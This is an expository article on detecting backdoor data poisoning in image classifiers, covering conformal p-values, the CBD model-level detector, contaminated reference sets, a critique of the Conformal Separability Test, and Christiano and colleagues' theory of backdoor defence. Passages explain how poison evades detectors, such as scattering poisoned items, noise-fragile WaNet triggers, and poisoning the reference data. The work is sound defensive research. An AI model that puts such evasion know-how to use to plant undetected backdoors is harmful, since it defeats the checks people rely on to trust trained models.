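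A defender can sometimes repair a weakness without knowing where it came from. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model to ignore patch triggers, repeatedly generating new ones against it during training. The success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that replace half of the picture still worked every time.

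## How do conformal tests work, and what do they guarantee?

The likelihood-ratio test and higher criticism need an accurate description of clean data, which nobody has for photographs. Conformal tests replace that description with a reference set. They limit false alarms however complicated the data are, but they don't guarantee that the defender will catch any poison.

### From a strangeness score to a p-value

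The defender first chooses a strangeness score, a rule that gives stranger items higher numbers. For a labelled photograph, the score might be the distance between its features and those of the nearest training photograph with the same label. Any rule works, including the output of a neural network, as long as the defender fixes it without using the reference set or the suspect item. If the rule were fitted to the reference items, they would look less strange than a new clean item. Defenders therefore usually split their trusted data, training the score on one part and keeping the other as the reference set.

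Suppose the n reference items have scores s₁, …, s_n and the suspect item has score s. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference items with sᵢ ≥ s)/(n + 1).

Suppose nine reference photographs score 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.8 and 5.2, and a suspect photograph labelled "airliner" scores 4.1. One reference photograph scores at least as high, so p = (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. This is weak evidence of poisoning, because a clean photograph would be among the two strangest of ten 20% of the time. Even a score of 100 would only lower p to 0.1, the lowest value possible with nine reference photographs. A defender who wants to flag photographs at the 5% level needs at least 19 reference photographs.

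If the suspect item is clean, p is at most ε with probability at most ε. The proof uses only exchangeability, which makes a clean suspect equally likely to be any of the n + 1 items in the pool formed by the suspect and the n reference items. An item is called extreme if at most ε(n + 1) items in the pool, counting itself, score at least as high as it does, so the suspect has p ≤ ε exactly when it is extreme. There can be at most ε(n + 1) extreme items, because they all score at least as high as the lowest-scoring extreme item, and at most ε(n + 1) items do. The chance that a clean suspect is extreme is therefore at most ε(n + 1)/(n + 1) = ε.

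### Prediction sets

The same calculation can give a list of plausible labels for a picture, called the prediction set. The defender scores the picture with each possible label and keeps the labels whose p-value exceeds ε.

Suppose the suspect photograph scores 1.7 with the label "fighter jet", 4.1 with "airliner" and 6.3 with "helicopter". Comparing these with the nine reference scores gives p-values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. At ε = 0.1 the prediction set contains "fighter jet" and "airliner", and at ε = 0.2 it contains only "fighter jet". For a clean picture, the set leaves out the true label only if that label's p-value is at most ε. This happens with probability at most ε, so the set includes the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

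*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that this guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. A better score only makes the sets smaller. The guarantee fails if an attacker alters the new pictures, because the altered pictures are no longer exchangeable with the reference set. Esfandiari and colleagues build their detector, the Conformal Separability Test, on conformal prediction.

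### Few false alarms, but no promise of detection

The test catches poison only if poisoned items tend to get higher strangeness scores than clean ones. If a defender used a random number as the score, the p-values would be valid, but at ε = 5% the test would flag 5% of clean items and 5% of poisoned ones. A score based on sharpness would be no better against magenta squares. An attacker who knows the score can also design poisoned items that don't score higher than clean ones. No score works against every attack, because the theorem of Pichler and colleagues rules out a universal detector for photographs.

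The limit on false alarms also holds only on average over the reference sets that the defender might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, when scores have no ties, the false positive rate varies between reference sets according to a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is ε(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 reference items and ε = 10%, there is about a 6% chance that the defender's false positive rate is above 15%. Smaller thresholds need more data. Even with 1,599 reference items and ε = 1%, there is about a 3% chance that the rate is above 1.5%.

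Bates and colleagues therefore propose raising the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference items, one version of this adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to about 0.0046. Larger p-values give the defender a firmer guarantee, but the test catches fewer poisoned items.

### Testing many items

Testing 10,000 clean photographs at ε = 5% produces about 500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the defender flags only items with p ≤ 0.000005. The chance of any false alarm in a clean collection is then at most 5%, so the procedure also serves as a dataset-level test. But the smallest possible p-value with n reference items is 1/(n + 1), so the defender needs at least 199,999 reference items to flag anything.

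A less demanding goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are clean. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all m suspect items, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rε/m, and flags the r items with the smallest p-values. The p-values are dependent because they all use the same reference set. If the reference items happen to be unusually ordinary, the p-values of all the suspect items tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below ε.

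Suppose 100 of the 10,000 photographs have magenta squares and the score ranks all 100 above every reference item. With 1,999 reference items, each of the 100 has p = 0.0005, and the procedure can flag items with that p-value if there are at least 100. On average, about five clean photographs also outrank the whole reference set, so the procedure flags about 105 items, and about 5% of the flags are false. With only 999 reference items, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure can flag items with that p-value only if there are at least 200. It would almost certainly flag nothing, even though the score separates the poisoned photographs perfectly.

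Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb for how many reference items are enough. If a defender who knew the clean distribution would detect at least k outliers among m suspects at a false discovery rate of ε, then about m/(kε) reference items are enough to do nearly as well. For 10,000 suspects at 5%, that is 2,000 reference items if k is 100, 20,000 if k is 10, and 200,000 if k is 1. They also prove that with far fewer reference items than suspects, no procedure can both control the false discovery rate and match the informed defender in every case.

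Randomisation can remove the lower limit on p-values. The defender gives each top-ranked item a random p-value between 0 and 0.0005, instead of giving them all 0.0005. Deng and Fu (2026) prove in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the false discovery guarantee still holds if the random values are independent of the scores. The defender may then flag items when the ordinary p-values would allow no flags. But the lowest values go to tied items at random, and giving them to the strangest items instead can invalidate the guarantee. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation does not generally replace a larger reference set.

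Controlling the false discovery rate also limits only the average share of false flags. In the example with 1,999 reference items, there is about a 6% chance that at least 15 clean photographs outrank the whole reference set, which would make 13% or more of the flags false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends the method to give upper bounds on the actual share of false flags.

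A defender who only wants to know whether a dataset contains any poison might combine the p-values with Fisher's method. This can produce far too many false positives, because Fisher's method assumes the p-values are independent and the shared reference set makes them dependent. Bates and colleagues show that when both sets are large and there are three times as many suspects as reference items, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has an average rate of 20.5% across reference sets. For one reference set in ten, the rate is about 72% or higher. They give a correction that brings the average back to 5%.

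*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) combines conformal p-values to test whether the share of outliers in a dataset exceeds a chosen limit. Having more suspect items makes contamination easier to detect with this test, but it makes individual items harder to flag because each p-value must meet a stricter threshold.

### Testing data as they arrive

When a dataset grows item by item, the defender wants to detect any change as soon as it happens. One way is to compare each new item with all the earlier ones and compute a conformal p-value, breaking ties at random. If the sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this result to Vladimir Vovk in 2002.

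The test then works like a series of bets against exchangeability. The defender starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each item. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the data are exchangeable, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Mathematicians call the capital in a fair game a martingale. By Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, the chance that such capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If the defender raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the test runs. If the p-values suddenly stayed near 0.1, the alarm would come after 14 items.

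In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested a more flexible betting scheme on ratings of Portuguese wines. They trained programs to predict the quality of white wines, ran the test on more white wines, and then switched to reds. In one experiment, the capital rose to about 10⁷⁰.

How quickly the alarm came depended heavily on the score, even though all the tests had the same limit on false alarms. The tests used 1,000 white wines as a reference, followed by 1,000 reds, with an alarm threshold of 100. The median delay was 29 red wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training wine, and 70 when it was the signed error of a random forest, a common prediction method. When the score was the size of a different program's errors, the median delay was 720 wines, and the alarm never came in at least a quarter of the runs.

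The guarantee restricts how the defender can use the data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that if the bets could depend on the full data, any fair betting scheme would have constant capital and could detect nothing. The bets must therefore depend only on the p-values. For the same reason, according to *Testing exchangeability* (2021), the defender may not inspect the raw data to decide when to stop. That paper also suggests that Vovk's approach is particularly strong when the distribution changes partway through the sequence.

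A poisoner who uploads 100 altered photographs in one batch creates such a change, but one who scatters them at random does not, because, as Vovk and colleagues remark, shuffling a dataset always makes it exchangeable. The chance of an alarm at a threshold of 100 is then at most 1%, whatever the poison looks like and whatever score the defender uses. A defender who shuffles the data before testing also destroys any evidence in its order.

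Placing trusted items at the start restores some of the evidence, because the sequence now changes where the suspect items begin. The test can still miss rare poison, because with the bet above, the capital tends to shrink unless about a tenth of the suspects have p-values near zero. A bet that pays only for very small p-values would detect rarer poison better. Evidence can also stop accumulating, because later suspects are compared with earlier ones that may be poisoned. In some of the wine experiments, the capital stopped growing once the sequence contained enough red wines that new ones no longer looked unusual.

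### Testing a trained model

A conformal test can also be applied to a whole suspect model. *CBD* (certified backdoor detector), by Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), presents such a test, which also needs a small set of clean images.

The strangeness score is based on the idea that a small, reliable trigger means every picture is close to the region where the model gives the attacker's chosen label. The defender takes one correctly classified picture from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records how often the model gives each label. The defender then averages each label's frequency over the pictures, and the highest average is the score. If a clean model has four classes and the noise rarely changes its answer, each label gets about a quarter of the total, so the score is about 0.25. In a backdoored model, noise often pushes pictures from the other classes into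 the region of the attacker's label, which raises the score.

To build the reference set, the defender trains up to 100 models on the small set of clean pictures, using the same architecture as the suspect model, and computes their scores. These models are not exchangeable with the suspect, which was usually trained on far more data. Xiang and colleagues instead assume that clean suspect models tend to score lower than the reference models, which would keep false alarms down. Their measurements on four datasets support this assumption.

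The paper's main theorem states which attacks the test is certain to detect. Let Δ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the chosen pictures, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and c the cut-off obtained from the reference models. Let π be the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered picture that still get the attacker's label. Detection is guaranteed if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(c)),

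where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a value below z. The condition holds because removing the trigger moves the centre of the noise by at most Δ, and this can't reduce the share of the attacker's label below Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ). If σ is 1, c is 0.5 and π is 0.95, the theorem covers every trigger with Δ below 1.64. If π is only 0.6, the limit drops to 0.25. So the attacks with the strongest guarantee of detection are those whose triggers are small and resist noise.

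Xiang and colleagues tried 50 attacks with small random triggers on each of four datasets. The attacks poisoned between 8% and 15% of the training data, and every trigger worked at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Attacks with guaranteed detection | Attacks detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
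| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

Results were weaker for a standard trigger, a small square, on CIFAR-10. At a nominal level of 5%, the basic test flagged no clean models but detected only half of the attacks, and the theorem guaranteed detection for only 5% of them. Discarding the highest 20% of the reference scores raised the detection rate to 75% and the guaranteed rate to 25%, but the test then flagged 25% of clean models. That false-alarm rate is close to the theoretical limit for large reference sets, which is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%.

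The test can't detect WaNet, an attack that warps each picture slightly, because noise easily disrupts its trigger. Xiang and colleagues reply that a user can disable such a trigger by adding noise to the model's inputs and taking a majority vote over the answers. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or several target labels.

### When the reference set is contaminated

All these guarantees assume a clean reference set. If poison gets into it, the effect depends on how the poisoned items score.

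Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference photographs have magenta squares, and all 30 look stranger than any clean photograph. At ε = 1%, the test almost never flags a clean suspect. But it flags a suspect with a magenta square only if that suspect is among the ten strangest of 31 pictures, itself and the 30 reference photographs with squares, so it catches only about a third of such suspects. It would catch all of them if the reference set contained only the 970 clean photographs.

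Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general formula. If n₀ reference items are clean and n₁ are outliers, then

false positive rate ≤ ε − (n₁/(n₀ + 1))·(1 − ε − F),

where F is the average share of the outliers that score no higher than the test's cut-off. The test is therefore too cautious whenever F is below 1 − ε, which is usual if outliers tend to look strange. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics, where the signal that researchers are looking for can leak into the reference data. It warns that false alarms can exceed ε if the contamination is adversarial, if it has low scores, or if it also affects the training of the score.

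The damage an attacker can do depends on whether they can only add items to the reference set or can also replace them. If the 30 poisoned photographs are added and have low scores, F is 1 and the false positive rate rises only from 1% to about 1.03%. An attacker who can replace items can raise the rate to about 4% by swapping the 30 strangest clean photographs for dull ones.

Bashari and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary outliers. They used CIFAR-10 images as clean items and images from six other datasets as outliers, and set ε to 1%. The table shows the average false positive rate for different ways of treating the reference set.

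| Treatment of the reference set | 1% outliers | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Remove every outlier (not possible in practice) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Remove the highest-scoring items without checking | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Check the 50 highest-scoring items and remove the outliers | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

With 5% contamination, the test would have caught almost twice as many outliers with a perfectly cleaned reference set as with the untreated one. Removing the strangest items without checking them also discards unusual clean items, so ordinary test items start to look strange. Checking the 50 strangest items by hand avoids this. It recovered most of the lost power and caught 79% more outliers than using the untreated set. Checking 50 random items and using only the clean ones didn't work, because 50 reference items can't give a p-value as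 low as 1%.

Hand-checking works only if a person can recognise the contamination. The outliers in these experiments included handwritten digits, which are easy to spot among photographs of animals and vehicles. Clean-label poison would pass a hand-check. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) proposes a defence that doesn't require anyone to find the poison. The defence divides the reference data into separate parts, builds a prediction set from each, and keeps only the labels that appear in a majority of the sets. An attacker who has altered a few reference items can affect only the parts that contain those items.

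## Is an effective attack always detectable?

Esfandiari and colleagues claim that any attack that effectively poisons a dataset is detectable because it is effective. One version of this claim has a short proof that doesn't need conformal tests. It uses a test's advantage, which is the share of poisoned datasets it flags minus the share of clean datasets it flags. For datasets of N items, the largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between P0^N and P1^N.

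Suppose no test has an advantage above δ. Then poisoning the training data can raise the probability that the trained model has any given yes-or-no property, such as labeling a particular jet with a magenta square "airliner", by at most δ. This is because a defender can train a model on the suspect dataset and flag the dataset if the model has the property. This procedure is itself a test, so its advantage is at most δ. The general rule, called the data-processing inequality, is that no processing of the data, including training, can make two sources easier to tell apart.

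Now suppose an attack succeeds with probability s after training on poisoned data, and the same result occurs with probability b after training on clean data. Someone who knows the trigger can train a model, try the trigger, and flag the dataset if it works. The advantage of this test is s − b, and its average error is

½(1 − (s − b)).

If s is 95% and b is 1%, the average error is 3%.

Even a weak attack can be easy to detect if the defender can try the trigger on many pictures. Suppose the trigger works on 30% of pictures after poisoned training and on 5% after clean training. Testing one picture gives the defender an advantage of only 25 percentage points in telling the two cases apart. Out of 100 pictures, the trigger works on about 30 in the first case and about 5 in the second, so the defender can almost always tell which case it is.

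The argument also limits how closely effective poison can resemble clean data. The single-item bound limits the advantage s − b to at most k·TV(P0, Pb), so an attack with s − b = 0.94 and k = 100 needs a distance of at least 0.0094 between the clean and poison distributions, which still allows them to overlap heavily.

### One test for each attack

The argument gives a different test for each attack, because the defender has to know which trigger to try. Even if every attack is effective, there may be no single test that detects them all.

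For example, suppose honest collectors have mislabelled about 100 jets as "airliner" in a collection of 10,000 photographs. The attacker finds one more photograph of the kind the collectors tend to mislabel, labels it "airliner", and swaps it into the collection. The defender trains a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every new picture the label of the most similar training picture. The classifier then always labels the attacker's photograph "airliner", so s is 100%. After clean training, it might do so 5% of the time.

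Anyone who knows which photograph the attacker chose can look for it in the collection and will almost never be wrong. For anyone else, the attack only adds one mislabelled jet to a count that normally varies by about 10. The best test that doesn't use the attacker's choice has an error of about 48%, averaged over the photographs the attacker might have chosen. Every such test therefore has an error at least that high for at least one of those photographs.

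So the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues can still apply even when the attack is required to work. The damage in this example is limited to one photograph, though. A backdoor that has to work on any picture usually needs more poisoned items, which may leave more evidence.

Some dataset owners deliberately plant an effect that only they know how to test for. *Data Taggants* (2024) describes an owner who slightly alters some pictures in a dataset before releasing it, without changing their labels. A model trained on the dataset then tends to give secret labels to a set of secret pictures, the keys. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) applies the same idea to sound recordings and gives the p-value for the test. Because the owner picks the key labels at random, a model that never saw the dataset matches each one with probability 1/C,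 where C is the number of possible labels. If the suspect model matches T of K keys, the p-value is the probability that a binomial count with K trials and probability 1/C is at least T. With 20 keys and 10 labels, chance alone gives about two matches, and eight matches have a p-value of about 0.0004.

A poisoner can also add a watermark that makes the dataset recognisable. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* proves that, with a watermark of suitable length, the poison still works and the watermark remains detectable.

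### The Conformal Separability Test

Esfandiari and colleagues propose a test that compares a dataset known to be clean with a suspect dataset by examining one input at a time. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target label.

For each possible label y, the defender computes two conformal p-values for the input with that label. The first, p_C(y), ranks the labelled input against the clean data, and the second, p_S(y), ranks it against the suspect data. The test then keeps the smaller p-value for each label and takes the largest of these:

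p∩ = max over y of min(p_C(y), p_S(y)).

A label belongs to both prediction sets at threshold ε exactly when both of its p-values exceed ε. The two sets therefore share a label if p∩ is above ε, and the test flags the input otherwise.

The table gives invented p-values for a fighter jet with a magenta square.

| Label | Clean data | Suspect data | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
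| Airliner | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Helicopter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At ε = 0.05, the clean data give the prediction set {fighter jet} and the suspect data give {airliner}. The largest value in the last column is 0.03, so the test flags the picture. For the same jet without the square, "fighter jet" might have p-values of 0.66 and 0.64, so p∩ would be 0.64 and the test would not flag that picture.

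Earlier methods that used conformal prediction to find anomalies often assumed that each prediction set contained a single label. Esfandiari and colleagues designed their test to work with sets of several labels as well, because neural networks often produce them.

### Effective attacks and the theorem

The preprint's definition of an effective attack uses the same p-values. Take a triggered input whose original label is y and whose target label is t. The attack is empirically (1 − r)-effective on this input if two conditions hold:

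p_C(t) < min(r, p_C(y)),

and every label other than t has p_S ≤ r, while p_S(t) > r.

The first condition means that, given the clean data, the target label is implausible and less plausible than the original label. The second means that, given the suspect data, only the target label is plausible. The jet in the table meets both conditions with r = 0.05.

Lemma 3.37 of the preprint states that, under these conditions, the two prediction sets at threshold r have no label in common. This follows because the first condition excludes the target label from the clean set, and the second makes it the only label in the suspect set.

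Lemma 3.38 bounds how often this happens without poisoning. If the two datasets, each extended by the same new item, are exchangeable and independent of each other, the probability that p∩ is at most ε is no more than 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% at ε = 0.05.

The main result, Theorem 3.39, combines the lemmas and states that a clean exchangeable dataset and an effectively poisoned version of it are "conformally separable". This means that a new labelled item falls into both prediction sets with probability below (1 − ε)², which could not happen with two independent exchangeable datasets. The theorem does not specify how ε depends on r, or on what share of inputs the attack must be effective. Lemma 3.37 supports the more definite claim that, at any threshold of r or more, the test flags at least the share of triggered inputs on which the attack is (1 − r)-effective.

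### How much the theorem proves

None of the following objections comes from a published critique of the preprint, so readers should check them against the definitions above.

An attack is effective, by definition, when the target label is the only plausible one under the suspect data and is implausible under the clean data. The two prediction sets then have no label in common, which is what the test looks for, so detection follows almost directly. But an attacker wants the model to give the target label, which is a different goal from meeting this definition.

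An attack can achieve that goal without meeting the definition. Suppose the suspect data in the table give "fighter jet" a p-value of 0.20 instead of 0.03. "Airliner" still has by far the highest p-value, so the attacker may well get the answer they wanted. But p∩ is 0.20, so the test at ε = 0.05 misses the picture. The attack is effective only for r of 0.20 or more. To catch it, the defender has to raise the threshold to 0.20, where the limit in Lemma 3.38 is 36%.

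Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions depend on the strangeness score. If the score ignores the label, for example, every label of a picture has the same p-value, so no attack counts as effective under their definitions, even though the backdoor would still work.

Xiang and colleagues' theorem for their model-level test is more informative about attacks, because its condition concerns the size of the trigger and how well it survives noise. A defender who knows the trigger can measure both without running the test. Xiang and colleagues hope that other defences will eventually disable every attack too weak for guaranteed detection.

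### A limit on false alarms

A lemma by Esfandiari and colleagues shows that the test flags a new item with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)² if the item is exchangeable with both datasets. A clean item meets this condition when both datasets are clean, so the lemma limits false alarms. Esfandiari and colleagues describe the bound as a limit on the false negative rate, but it does not limit how often the test misses a triggered input.

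The lemma's assumption that the two extended datasets are independent also fails. They share the new item, so they can't be independent unless that item never varies. In the preprint's experiments they share most of their other items too. But the bound barely changes without independence. Each prediction set misses the true label of a clean item with probability at most ε, so at least one of them misses it with probability at most 2ε, whether or not the datasets are independent. At ε = 0.05, this raises the limit on false alarms from 9.75% to 10%.

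Nor is dependence evidence of poisoning. An exact copy of a clean dataset depends on the original completely.

### Experiments with patches

Esfandiari and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and on the GTSRB traffic sign dataset. They trained one model on clean data and others on data in which some pictures had a 7 × 7 pixel patch and a false label. The pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, so the patch covers about 5% of each. They then ran the test on 500 pictures with the patch and 500 without it, none of which the models had seen in training.

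The table shows how often the patch produced the target label, how many patched pictures the test missed, and how many clean pictures it flagged.

| Dataset | Listed poison rate | Patch works | Missed, ε = 0.1 | Missed, ε = 0.01 | False alarms, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 10.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 47.8% | 48.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
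| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 43.8% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.2% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% |

The patch counts as successful on 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures even after clean training, probably because a tenth of the test pictures already belong to the target class. At a listed rate of 1%, the error rates are close to those of the best earlier method in the preprint's comparison. That method missed 1.7% of patched pictures on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on GTSRB, with false alarm rates of 1.8% and 0.4%.

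The test catches little when the attack has little effect, as the argument from effect to detectability would suggest. On GTSRB, the patch hardly works at 0.002% but works on most pictures at 0.01%, and the miss rate falls over the same range. Esfandiari and colleagues compare this jump to a phase transition and leave its causes as an open question.

The results also confirm that the theoretical bound applies to false alarms, since all the false alarm rates are within it but some miss rates are not. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 19%, but the test missed 27.1% of patched pictures on GTSRB at a listed false alarm rate of 0.01%. At ε = 0.01 the bound is about 2%, but the test missed 14.3% on GTSRB at a listed false alarm rate of 1%, although the patch worked on practically every picture.

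On CIFAR-10, the test flagged 9.8% of patched pictures even when the "suspect" dataset was identical to the clean one. No label was plausible for these pictures, so both prediction sets were empty. The test can therefore flag an input because it is unusual, even if nobody has poisoned the training data.

### Doubts about the reported figures

The listed poison rates are hard to interpret. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 0.002% is a single image, yet the patch worked 69% of the time at that rate. If the rates are fractions instead, 0.002 means 100 images, but the highest rate would mean that every training image was poisoned, and the model at that rate was still 93% accurate on clean images.

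The training procedure is a more likely explanation. Esfandiari and colleagues poisoned a new random selection of pictures on each pass through the training data, apparently for 200 passes on CIFAR-10. One picture per pass could therefore mean up to 200 different pictures over all of training. A listed rate of 0.1% would mean 50 pictures per pass, or about 9,000 different pictures in total, which is 18% of the dataset. An attacker who alters a stored dataset once can't change which pictures are poisoned on each pass, so these rates aren't comparable with those in most other work.

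Some of the GTSRB results can't come from a single run on 500 pictures, because 0.16% of 500 is less than one picture. They may be averages over several runs, or the set may have been larger.

More seriously, the preprint's formula for the strangeness score can rate a very likely label as stranger than an unlikely one. For a label with probability q, the score is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, divided by −q·ln q. If a model gives "airliner" a probability of 99% and "fighter jet" 1%, "airliner" scores 5.6 and "fighter jet" scores 1.2. The bound on false alarms holds for any fixed score, but unless the experiments used a different formula, it is unclear why the score should pick out poisoned pictures as well as the table suggests.

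### A clean-label attack

Esfandiari and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes small changes to many training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen target picture. The target is unaltered and does not appear in the training data. In each of 100 trials, the researchers trained one model on clean data and another on data with a poison rate of 1.1%, then ran the test on the target with ε = 0.15.

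The attack succeeded in 35% of the trials. The test had a false negative rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%, and Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that it would cut the attack's success rate to 3.5%. This implies that the 9% refers to successful attacks only, or about 3 misses out of 35, although 9% of 35% is 3.2%, not 3.5%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 2% and 23%.

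The result is still informative because the attack leaves no false labels or visible pattern in the training data for a reviewer to find. However, the researchers gave the test the target picture, and a defender with only the two datasets would not know which picture to try.

### Clean data and triggered inputs

In all these experiments, the clean dataset was a copy of the poisoned one from before the attack, so a defender could find every altered picture by comparing the two file by file. Esfandiari and colleagues have a broader use in mind, in which a data source was once clean and an attacker may have tampered with it since. The old and new data would then also differ for innocent reasons. For instance, a new kind of aircraft could make the two prediction sets disagree without any poisoning. The experiments don't show how often that would happen.

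The comparison works only if the supposedly clean data is actually clean. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* warns that an attacker who alters both the training data and the reference data can change prediction sets significantly. If the same backdoor were in both datasets, both prediction sets would contain "airliner" for a jet with a magenta square, and the test would detect no conflict.

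The test also needs inputs that carry the trigger, because a backdoored model answers ordinary pictures much as a clean one does.

With a patch attack, the suspect dataset contains triggered pictures, so the defender could run the test on every item in it. But when the labels are false, it may be enough to do a simpler check of whether a model trained on the clean data disagrees with them. The p-values would also lose their guarantee if the suspect model had already trained on the pictures being tested. With Witches' Brew, by contrast, the suspect dataset does not contain the target picture.

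The defender can also wait until the model is in use and test each incoming picture. The attacker eventually has to present the trigger or the target, and the defender doesn't need to know in advance what it looks like. This is probably the most natural use of the test, but it requires a second model trained on clean data. If that model is good enough, the defender could use it instead of the suspect one.

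### Recognising a trigger without a clean model

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who examines incoming inputs but has no clean model. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original rule f that gives each input one of two labels. A single input x* is then drawn at random from that distribution as the trigger. The attacker must find a second rule f* that gives x* the other label but differs from f on at most a fraction η of inputs.

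The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and must decide which. The defender has a full description of the rule and can draw further inputs and see how the rule labels them.

To check a suspect input, the defender draws a moderate number of random inputs, labels them with the rule, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the suspect input's label from them. If the rule is f*, the sample will rarely contain an input on which f* and f disagree, so the prediction usually matches the original label of x*. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the rule's label for the suspect input.

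The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it is unlikely to contain altered inputs. The size needed for learning depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. A known algorithm that uses m − 1 labelled inputs makes a wrong prediction with probability at most d/m. If d is 100 and m is 10,000, this is 1%. If η is one in a million, the chance that the sample contains an altered input is also at most about 1%.

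Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of a correct decision is 1 minus an amount proportional to d·η, or ½ if that is larger, where d is the VC dimension of the model class and η is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. A defender with unlimited computing power can therefore detect the trigger reliably only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in d. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension in the millions or more, and for such networks the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a million.

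The result also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Suppose every rule in the class gives the label 1 to exactly one input and 0 to all the others. If the attacker knew x* from the start, they could choose an original rule that gives x* the label 1 and replace it with one that gives the label 1 to some other random input. Whether or not the attacker replaced the rule, the defender would then almost always see a rule that gives the label 1 to one random input, along with a different random input. Detection would be no better than guessing, even though d is only 1.

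Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the magenta square.

### How much clean data is enough?

Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data their test needs. If there is too little, a model trained on it will often leave several labels plausible. Suppose that for the jet with the magenta square, a poorly trained clean model gives "airliner" a p-value of 0.30 instead of 0.02. The label's p-value from the suspect data is 0.71, so p∩ is at least 0.30 and the test doesn't flag the picture, even though the backdoor works as well as before.

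They suggest the amount required may depend on some measure of the model's complexity. They also ask whether some attacks provably can't be detected without clean data, and whether others might be detectable without it if the data have a suitable geometric structure. Outside classification, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson have already studied an attack that provably can't be detected without clean data, in which the forged sensor records are identical to another machine's honest records.

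## What do outlier filters and feature-based tests guarantee?

The Conformal Separability Test needs a whole clean dataset to compare with the suspect one. Most filters that practitioners use need only the suspect dataset, or that and a few clean items, but they rely on an assumption about how poisoned items differ from clean ones. For example, poisoned items might lie far from the rest, or keep their predicted label when the image is distorted.

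### Distance from the centre

The simplest filter removes the items farthest from their class average. It works badly on raw pictures because ordinary variation in thousands of pixels adds up and hides a large change in a few of them.

Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in clean CIFAR-10 pictures varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a clean picture from the average is then about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. A trigger that moves a picture by 5 in one direction adds only 25 to the squared distance, about a third of that standard deviation. A defender who knew the direction could measure along it alone, where the same trigger would shift the picture by five standard deviations.

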